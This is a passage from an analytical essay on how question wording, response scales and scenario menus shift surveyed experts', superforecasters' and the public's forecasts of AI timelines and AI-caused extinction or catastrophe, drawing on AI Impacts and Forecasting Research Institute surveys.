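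The choice between the dates matters for judgments of catastrophe because 2100, a common horizon for questions about extinction, falls between 2047 and 2116. A reader who believes the date for tasks, 2047, has decades of superhuman AI to worry about before 2100. Most readers see only that date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

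He recommends pooling the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 under his preferred method. That would stop people from choosing the date that suits them. But if the two groups were answering different questions, 2073 is not the answer to either. Publishing both dates side by side makes a worse headline but is more honest.

### Four questions about extinction

The same survey randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About half got a version with no time limit, a quarter one limited to the next 100 years, and a quarter one that specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The survey also asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

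| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run effect of machine intelligence is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

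The loss-of-control result is the clearest inconsistency. Extinction caused by an inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. A gap in means that large would rarely arise by chance with samples of this size, although it is small compared with the spread of opinion (a *d* of about 0.13). The 2022 edition found the same medians, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

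This looks like the conjunction fallacy among AI researchers, since the version that names a cause got higher answers. Some may also have read the question as "if we can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher number. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

The question about overall effects produced a lower mean, even though "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction and respondents were told to assume the technology would arrive. If these two features had any effect, they should have raised the answers. The mean was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

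In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace treats the result as robust because the median answer was 5% or 10% however she worded the question. This consistency is reasonable evidence that no single loaded phrase created the result, but weaker evidence that 5% is a considered estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is small but not negligible may write 5% out of habit in response to almost any wording. Asking for percentages rather than odds may encourage this.

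### Whether distance could explain these results

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 points. That drop could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 4 points. The share of people giving at least 10% fell by about 6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The time limit probably lowered the answers a little, as expected when a question covers a shorter period.

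The mean with the limit was 89% of the mean without it. Respondents who expect superhuman AI by 2047, the date for tasks, could sensibly think that most of the danger will come within a century, while those who expect it around 2116, the date for occupations, should place much more of the danger later. The small drop therefore fits the date for tasks better, unless respondents paid little attention to the limit.

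Construal level theory doesn't give a clear prediction here. Mentioning a century might make extinction feel nearer than leaving the date open, or it might remind people how far off it could be. Wakslak and Trope's work on abstraction implies that nearness raises probability estimates. If so, the time limit should raise answers in the first case and lower them in the second. Answers were slightly lower with the limit, but that would be expected without any effect of distance, because extinction within a century can't be more likely than extinction at any time. A small effect of distance could still have gone undetected. Even if the largest estimate from the 78-laboratory replication, 0.12 standard deviations, applied in full to probability as well as abstraction, it would move these answers by less than 3 points.

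A supporter of the theory could make a stronger case from the difference between the two timing formats. A date 40 years away might feel remote and make a milestone seem unlikely, while a stated probability of 90% might make it feel close and suggest an early date. That would produce later dates in the fixed-years format, as the expert survey found. But the replication found no sign that likelihood changes how abstractly people think. An effect of distance should also presumably grow with distance, yet the answers for tasks differed by the same factor of two at 5 and 10 years as at 20 and 40.

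The theory explains even less about the difference between answers on tasks and occupations. The group asked about tasks and the group asked about occupations both answered in the same month of 2023, with the same question formats and almost the same dates, but their answers were 69 years apart. The largest effect in the survey therefore came from how people understood the milestone, or from what they had just been asked to think about.

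### What has happened to the 2023 forecasts

These dates reflect what researchers thought in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another edition of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, the review of forecasting methods still used the 2023 edition as the most recent large expert survey, although it noted that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power had moved to the 2030s.

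*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted a lot, but comparing the two percentages can't measure the shift because one question is about policy and the other about optimism.

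Other forecasts have moved much further than the expert survey had by 2023. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Their group includes AI 2027's lead author, Kokotajlo, and has long expected faster progress than most. But they describe underestimating progress in their own earlier forecasts, and this error was common. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

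That record favours the fixed-probabilities format for now, because that format produced the earlier dates. It doesn't show that the format is better at eliciting what people know. When progress is faster than nearly everyone expected, any wording that leads to earlier answers will look more accurate, even if it does so for reasons unrelated to people's knowledge.

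## How the response scale changes estimates of rare catastrophes

The scale on which people write down a probability can change their estimates far more than the wording of a milestone, which moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 2% on one scale and 1 in 30 million on another.

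### The survey of 912 graduates

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and the US. They first gave percentage probabilities for some of the same risks that the tournament's participants were forecasting.

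The institute then gave these people a different version of the questions. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Instead of giving a percentage, participants filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio of the two |
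|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This is the survey behind the factor of nearly a million that Grace and colleagues cite. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government could justify enormous spending on prevention using the first figure, but very little using the second.

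However, the ratio between the two risk estimates stayed roughly the same. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they filled in X. The ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view of AI's share of the risk, but these people may have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other threats despite having almost no sense of how large either number should be.

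### Two changes at once

The follow-up both changed the scale and added the examples, so the medians for extinction caused by AI can't show which change lowered the estimates.

| Scale | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Unknown |
| "1 in X" | Unknown | 1 in 30 million |

Researchers could fill in the table by randomly assigning new participants to the four versions. Those who read the examples and answered in percentages would need to see the examples as percentages too, with lightning as 0.0003%. If they still answered about 2%, and people who filled in X without examples gave tiny probabilities, the scale would explain the difference. If the first group gave tiny probabilities and the second answered about 2%, the examples would explain it. The scale and the examples might also work together, since reading about lightning may have little effect on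 people who would have to type five or six decimal places to give a similarly small percentage.

Using new participants would also remove the effect of having answered before. Everyone in the institute's survey filled in X some time after giving a percentage. Someone who had said 2%, and was then asked the same question with a list of very rare events, might reasonably have concluded that the researchers thought 2% was too high.

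The institute has tried one variation, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When his team removed the least probable examples from the list and questioned the public again, several people chose the lowest probability still listed. They still had to fill in X themselves, so the list must have influenced them. They apparently meant that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their number depended on which examples the researchers included. Karger didn't say how many people did this or how far the median moved, so we still can't tell how much of the fall from 2% came from the scale and how much from the examples.

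### Explanations for the gap

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards a number they already have in mind. A request for a percentage brings to mind the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely won't want to write 0%, which means impossible, so she writes 1%, 2% or 5%. To express 1 in 30 million, she would have to type 0.0000033%. If she is asked to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead, she can divide the risk by a thousand by typing three more zeros.

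Some of the public's other answers fit this explanation. Their median estimate for the chance of extinction from nuclear war was 1% both by 2030 and by 2050, as if 1% were the lowest possible answer. But their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so at least half of them gave answers far below 1% when an event seemed remote enough. Answering in whole percentages therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

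Karger thinks people have little feel for rare events because most of what happens on a normal day isn't rare, and that they often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist and then answered about 15%. On the other scale, that is roughly 1 in 7, a high probability for someone who says she has to be an optimist.

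People may also write 50% to mean that they have no idea. Karger expects that a random passer-by in New York would often give this answer to a hard forecasting question. In their survey on machine experience, Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that an event with a 50% chance is as likely to happen as not. This explanation may help people who would otherwise use 50% to mean "I don't know", but it won't help someone who reasons that extinction will either happen or not and that she has no grounds for favouring either outcome.

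People who answer 50% because they have no idea distort the mean much more than the median. If 20 people in a group of 100 do this, they alone add 10 percentage points to the group's mean. The median moves only from about the 40th-lowest answer among the other 80 people to about the 50th-lowest. An earlier poll of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities may show some of this effect. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so a large share of people must have answered well above 1%. Some of them may have had no idea, and others may have been frightened. In the institute's survey, the median of 2% is too low for uninformed answers of 50% to be the main reason it exceeds 1 in 30 million.

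The "1 in X" format may itself suggest a small probability. People usually see it used for lotteries and lightning strikes, and see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where most numbers are between 5% and 95%. A participant could take the format as a hint that the researchers expect a large X.

The same probability can also feel different on the two scales. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as smaller when it is described as "5%" than when it is described as happening to "1 in 20 people". If 0.1% sounds negligible but 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming, a person who wants to express a negligible risk will choose an X much larger than 1,000. This could push answers in the observed direction, but the research concerns how people react to numbers they are given, and the effect is very unlikely to be nearly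 large enough to turn 2% into 1 in 30 million.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but tend to give an unlikely event too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A survey about extinction has to ask people to think about it, so the question may inflate the belief it is meant to measure. That could have happened on both scales, so it can't easily explain the gap, but it is a reason to suspect that the higher figure is too high.

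### Whether experts and superforecasters are affected

The public's percentages for extinction from AI fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, and its AI experts, whose median was 3%. Karger says this should make readers cautious about the professionals' figures too. If people who said 2% could go on to say 1 in 30 million, people who said 0.38% or 3% might do the same.

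An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed in a personal comment beneath the institute's announcement of the results. The employee argued that the question would influence experts less because most of them had already formed views about these risks, and would influence superforecasters less because they are more used to working with probabilities than the public is. A critic in the same discussion accepted that both groups would probably be less affected, but replied that the effect on them could be much weaker than the effect on the public and still be huge.

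The critic imagined the superforecasters' estimate falling by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, which would make their medians about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The superforecasters would then be slightly more worried than the experts, so even the finding that experts are more pessimistic depends on the scale affecting both groups about equally. There is no evidence for these particular factors, but the tournament's data don't rule them out.

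The superforecasters' other answers give some support to the employee. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030. Their lowest non-zero estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times smaller than their highest. Many of them could therefore express tiny probabilities on a percentage scale, and a forecaster who enters 0.0001% for 2030 and 0.4% for 2100 has probably chosen the larger number deliberately.

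A forecaster who can write down a tiny probability can't necessarily estimate it accurately. Suppose she gives each of 100 events a chance of 1 in a million and none of them happens. Her record looks perfect, but there would still be a 99% chance of seeing none if the true chance of each were 1 in 10,000. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much less extreme answers. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a defence of the superforecasting programme against the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, accepts that it is unclear how much the programme's methods can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits on how well skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

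A direct test would be fairly inexpensive because the institute already has panels of both groups. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not repeated the "1 in X" exercise with either group, and no test appears to have been published since. The employee's view seems more likely than not to be right about superforecasters, but it is less convincing for AI researchers who answer a short survey without the months of discussion that the tournament involved.

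### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

The second time, participants had the help of examples that taught them what small probabilities look like but contained no information about AI. A very small probability is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and the examples alone do not establish 1 in 30 million as the public's real opinion. Readers who are sceptical about AI risk may still prefer that figure because participants had more help in giving it, and may treat 2% as an accident of the percentage scale.

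Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. They consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The argument may rest on a bad theory, apply a good theory through a bad model, or contain a mistake in the calculations. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

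P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the risk that remains if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. In the example, both numbers in the second term are one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails.

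One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that staff give the wrong dose 1–2% of the time, although the arithmetic is simple and a patient's life may depend on it.

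Suppose someone has an argument that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 30 million. She allows a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and thinks the risk would be 1% in that case. Her overall probability should be

(1/30,000,000 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. This is some 3,000 times higher than the figure she started with. If she wants to keep an overall estimate of 1 in 30 million, and still thinks the risk would be 1% if she were wrong, she can allow no more than a 1 in 300,000 chance of being wrong. Few people could claim that much confidence in an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

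Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty can in general lower a probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in 30 million has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. For the same reason, an estimate that catastrophe is nearly certain would have to come down. Estimates between these extremes barely change, so with the same two allowances of 1%, an estimate of 2% becomes 1.99%.

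The formula doesn't establish that either 2% or 1 in 10,000 is right, because its result depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument fails and the risk if it does. If both are 0.1%, the total is about 1 in 970,000, and if both are 10%, it is 1 in 100. The risk if the argument fails is also hard for people to judge. Someone who thinks in percentages may put it at 1%, while someone who has just read about lightning may put it at 1 in a million, which would leave her total at about 1 in 23 million. The formula can show that a tiny estimate is overconfident, but the response scale can still affect the numbers people put into it.

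It also applies most naturally to explicit arguments, which the survey's participants may not have had. Their lower figures are still hard to defend. Ord and colleagues put the annual chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, or roughly 1 in 13 million between 2022 and 2100. The public's median for extinction from every cause is slightly lower, at 1 in 15 million. Some large impacts might leave survivors, but the public's estimate still leaves very little probability for extinction from nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

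Comparisons with past events also tend to give figures higher than 1 in 30 million. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected groups of events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the impacts of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, they implied a chance of extinction from such AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Critics can reasonably reply that none of these events is similar enough. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is far more unusual than events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, which forecasters can compare with other political upheavals. This objection, if correct, removes one reason to think that 1 in 30 million is too low, but it isn't evidence for that figure.

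### Headline medians for extinction risk

The best-known estimate, the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, comes from a question that asked for a percentage. Nobody knows how the same researchers would have answered if asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their answers might have stayed close to 5%, as one would expect if their views were settled, or they might have been much lower.

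The usual margin of error doesn't reflect the effect of the response scale, because it covers only chance differences between samples of people. For the tournament's superforecasters, the upper end of the 95% interval around the median probability of extinction by 2100 was only about twice the lower end. Recruiting ten times as many people would have narrowed the interval further, but it would not have shown how the scale affected their answers.

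Reporting the mean instead of the median could hide the effect of the scale. If 99 people say 1 in 30 million and one says 50%, the median is 1 in 30 million but the mean is 0.5%, about 150,000 times higher. A few worried or confused respondents could therefore keep the mean near the level people expect from percentage surveys, even if almost everyone else gave a tiny number.

We can't yet use track records to decide which scale to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Karger advises people to keep using the estimates, because officials who refuse to consult a forecast still rely on an unstated one of their own, but to allow for more uncertainty in any calculation based on them. That is sensible for the experts' figures,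 which may turn out to be fairly stable, but it doesn't help with the public's, because a cost-benefit analysis that allows for anything between 2% and 1 in 30 million will support almost any policy.

Medians can still be usefully compared when the response scale stays the same. If a panel's median answer to the same question doubles from one year to the next, its members have probably become more worried, even if neither number is close to the true risk.

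## How a set of scenarios steers forecasts

The options in a question can influence people's answers as much as its scale. Suppose the office worker has to say whether AI in 2030 will be impressive, astonishing or superhuman. She may think it will hardly improve, but the nearest answer is "impressive". After reading the other two, she may also wonder whether her view is too cautious.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives its standing panel three written scenarios for AI in 2030. It has asked panellists which scenario will best match what happens, and how probable a global catastrophe would be under the slowest and fastest scenarios. Critics have objected to the choice of scenarios and to how the institute reported the answers.

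### The panel and its three scenarios

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they recruited the kind of experts policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Since June 2025, these experts have answered regular surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts, so they had more time to read the questions carefully than most survey respondents do.

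Most of the questions have answers that somebody can look up later, such as how much of America's electricity AI will use. There is no such answer for the general level of AI progress, so in summer 2025 the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. The table summarises them. The moderate column follows Futurism's description, in *Cloudy Forecast*, of a related survey of economists.

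| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Runs research labs semi-autonomously | Does years of research in days or weeks |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | High-quality novels | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Other work | Handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours | Completes complex projects with oversight | Outcompetes any human software engineer |
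| Share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose it | 28% | 49% | 23% |

Panellists were instructed to consider what AI could do, even if regulation or habit prevented people from using it. An ability counted only if AI cost no more than a human professional and, typically, was at least as reliable. The question was which scenario would best match the general level of progress, so panellists didn't have to expect every detail of a scenario to come true.

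### Whether the slow scenario was too fast

Three days after the institute published its results, Bouchard objected to the set of scenarios in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). She argued that even the slow scenario described AI that had matched, or nearly matched, human intelligence in general. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate therefore had no suitable option, and anyone who took the slow scenario as the least that could reasonably happen might raise their own forecast. Bouchard would have made the lowest option one in which AI improves little or not at all before 2031.

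Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. He thought the panellists could understand this. He also said that a longer list of scenarios would tire respondents and worsen their answers, and that the survey's other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

This is a reasonable defence of offering only three scenarios, but it doesn't address anchoring. A panellist can understand that "slow" includes stagnation and still be influenced by a page of text about AI that books holidays and writes songs. The Stanford doctors who saw three extra diagnoses halved their average estimate for gastroenteritis, although they knew the shorter list's "none of the above" covered the same illnesses. A fourth scenario called "stagnation" might similarly have taken a large share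 from the other three.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers were reassuring. If panellists had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would presumably have expected most of the panel to choose it, but the average expert expected only 28% to do so. Bouchard replied that people could read almost any result as reassuring. A figure of 95% would have suggested that the framing hadn't swayed panellists, while 28% was supposed to show that the framing wasn't a problem to begin with. She is right that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The 28% is some evidence that most panellists didn't share her reading of the scenario, but anchoring could have produced the same figure.

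They also disagreed about what the slow scenario meant. Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau close to current abilities, while Bouchard saw it as a huge advance. According to Murphy, some people thought AI had already reached that level in 2025. One commenter found this hard to believe, since in the scenario AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

As of late 2026, Bouchard's view that the slow scenario was extremely ambitious looks wrong, at least for work done on computers. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when its survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. By 8 May, METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that could complete tasks of just over three hours,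 already close to what the panel expected for the end of the year. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The physical parts of the scenario are less certain. In it, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. AI's success at programming is also weak evidence about progress in robotics. Still, the scenario as a whole now seems a fairly cautious forecast for 2030.

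That doesn't justify the menu, because the survey was meant to record what experts believed in 2025, including any who wrongly expected stagnation, and the options made such people hard to identify. If the menu did push forecasts upwards, it may, like the fixed-probabilities format, have made them more accurate by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark scores had exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations by the end of 2025.

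AI has already passed parts of the slow scenario, so a panellist asked to imagine that scenario holding in 2030 must assume that progress nearly stops. Keeping the wording fixed lets the institute compare answers over time, but the slow scenario is a much stranger assumption in 2026 than it was in 2025.

### Vote shares and probabilities

The second criticism was about what the percentages meant. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario. But the experts were asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

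Bouchard explained the difference with the example of a volcano. Suppose researchers ask what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted between now and then. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it did, so the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks the probability of an eruption is 51% might therefore answer 100%.

Panellists might instead have given an average that allowed for both outcomes. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't, then

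expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

An expected share of 23% is compatible with very different probabilities, depending on how reliable the panellist thinks her colleagues will be.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original wording was correct only for someone who expected every panel member to be right. The shares in the other rows are invented, but some disagreement is likely because people reading the slow scenario in 2025 couldn't agree whether it had already happened.

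Murphy asked about the panel because there is no official record of whether AI progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. He compared this to earlier research that used a crowd's judgment to score questions with no objective answer. The drawback is that people have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress.

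By early December 2025, after further criticism from Bouchard and another forum writer, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the correction doesn't change how people understood the question when they answered it. One of the panel's forecasters admitted on the forum that he had misread it, and thought this was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Others may have misread it too, so the 23% probably mixes predicted vote shares with ordinary probabilities.

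### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked panellists to assume that one of the scenarios had come true by 2030, and then to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe, as usual, as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute reports these medians for experts.

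| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute puts the difference at roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. These questions asked for probabilities directly, so the confusion about vote shares doesn't affect them.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would first frighten governments into imposing protections. Such a warning is quite likely according to the panel's forecasts, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that a single event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do at least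 $100 billion in damage by 2050.

The panel also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the expert median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total under slow progress is about 7%. That leaves about 5% for other causes in both scenarios. The calculation is rough because it combines medians of different quantities, but it suggests experts thought faster AI progress would raise the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes. Some panellists rejected this separation, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

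The figures for 2100 are harder to explain. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next 70 years open. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050. Slow progress until 2030 might therefore delay such systems by some years, but they would probably still arrive this century.

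Between 2050 and 2100, the medians rise by 1 percentage point under slow progress and by 5 points under rapid progress, so the later risk is also about five times as high under rapid progress. A delay could greatly reduce the risk if governments used the extra years well, but most of the difference between the two scenarios should then appear early. Experts may think that a world with superhuman AI in 2030 will have far more powerful and dangerous systems by 2070. Or they may have decided that rapid progress was about five times as dangerous and applied the same factor to each date.

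These forecasts also don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid progress might also be one in which companies had neglected safety or governments had refused to regulate, and these things could cause some of the extra deaths. Slowing AI without changing them might reduce the risk by much less. The institute describes its scenarios as only partially identifying the risk that rapid progress adds.

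### Combining the forecasts

A newspaper report that "experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century" would omit the assumption of rapid progress. An overall estimate has to weight all the scenarios, including the moderate one, for which the institute's summary gives no figure.

Suppose we treat the 2025 vote shares as probabilities, which gives 28% for slow, 23% for rapid and the remaining 49% for moderate. If m is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress, the overall risk is

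(0.28 × 2%) + (0.49 × m) + (0.23 × 10%) = 2.86% + 0.49m.

The moderate risk presumably lies between the other two. If it is 2%, the total is about 3.8%, and if it is 10%, the total is about 7.8%, so the total depends heavily on the missing figure.

The range is only an illustration, partly because medians don't combine this way. Imagine three experts who all think slow and rapid progress are equally likely and are the only possibilities. The first puts the risk at 1% under slow progress and 30% under rapid progress, the second says 2% and 4%, and the third says 10% in both cases. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the real survey, and their average is 6%. But the experts' overall estimates are 15.5%, 3% and 10%, so the median overall estimate is 10%.

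The weights are also doubtful, because they are predictions of votes and the institute collected them almost a year before the risk estimates. Its panellists came to expect a larger impact from AI in the meantime, so they would probably now give the slow scenario less weight. If they moved 15 percentage points of weight from the slow scenario to the rapid one, the range would become 5.0% to 9.0%.

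Economists gave different weights in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a related survey that used the same kind of scenarios. According to Futurism, they gave moderate progress an average probability of 47% and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. With the same estimates of catastrophe, these weights give a total of 3.1% to 6.9%. In most comparisons, switching between the sets of weights changes the total by less than two percentage points, whereas the uncertainty about moderate progress changes it by about four.

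It would be better to ask each panellist for the probability of each scenario, the risk under each, and an overall risk. The institute could then check whether her overall risk matched the average of her scenario risks, weighted by their probabilities, and ask her to reconsider if it didn't. This is practical, since participants in the economic survey gave forecasts under all three scenarios as well as one with no scenario assumed.

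Asking for the parts of a forecast separately would also show why experts disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they expected it at different times. The same might be true of catastrophe. If so, a better forecast of the speed of AI progress would do little to resolve the disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

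### Seeing both scenarios

If the same people answered under both the slow and the rapid scenario, answering both may have enlarged the difference between their estimates. A panellist who has just written 2% for slow progress and is then asked about rapid progress can see that the researchers are interested in the speed of AI. If she thinks that speed matters, she will want to write a clearly higher number. People also like round numbers, and the next obvious ones above 2% are 5% and 10%. She might write 10%, five times her first answer, without having any reason to prefer it to 6%.

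With separate groups, the difference might be much smaller. If people write 5% out of habit for almost any serious but unlikely disaster, as some of Grace and colleagues' respondents may have done, a group that read only about slow progress and one that read only about rapid progress might both write 5%. This wouldn't mean they considered the two worlds equally dangerous, since neither group would have had another scenario to compare with its own.

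Showing people both scenarios is therefore probably better for learning whether they think faster progress is more dangerous, which the experts clearly do. It is less reliable for learning how much more dangerous they think it is. The size of the difference also seems to depend on the subject, which is some evidence that the experts weren't responding purely mechanically to the two scenarios. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be only about 1.5 times as high under rapid progress ($70 billion) as under slow progress ($46 billion). However, panellists could start from last year's cybercrime losses of nearly $21 billion, and they had no such figure for catastrophes.

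Murphy said in November 2025 that the panel's surveys included tests of framing, and that the institute would publish more about them. Its summaries of the two surveys from spring 2026 don't report any such tests. A useful test would randomly give some panellists only the slow scenario, others only the rapid one, and the rest both. If the ratio were about five whether panellists saw one scenario or both, readers could be more confident that it reflects what experts believe about speed. The institute could test Bouchard's objection in the same survey by also showing half of the panellists a stagnation scenario.

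## What warnings and stories do to public opinion on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists read scenarios that researchers wrote to measure opinion. Most people instead learn about AI catastrophe from news headlines, talks and campaigns, which are often meant to change opinion. Experiments suggest that such warnings make people a little more worried about catastrophe. Polls find that most Americans are already worried, although the size of the majority depends heavily on the question.

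### Headlines about catastrophe

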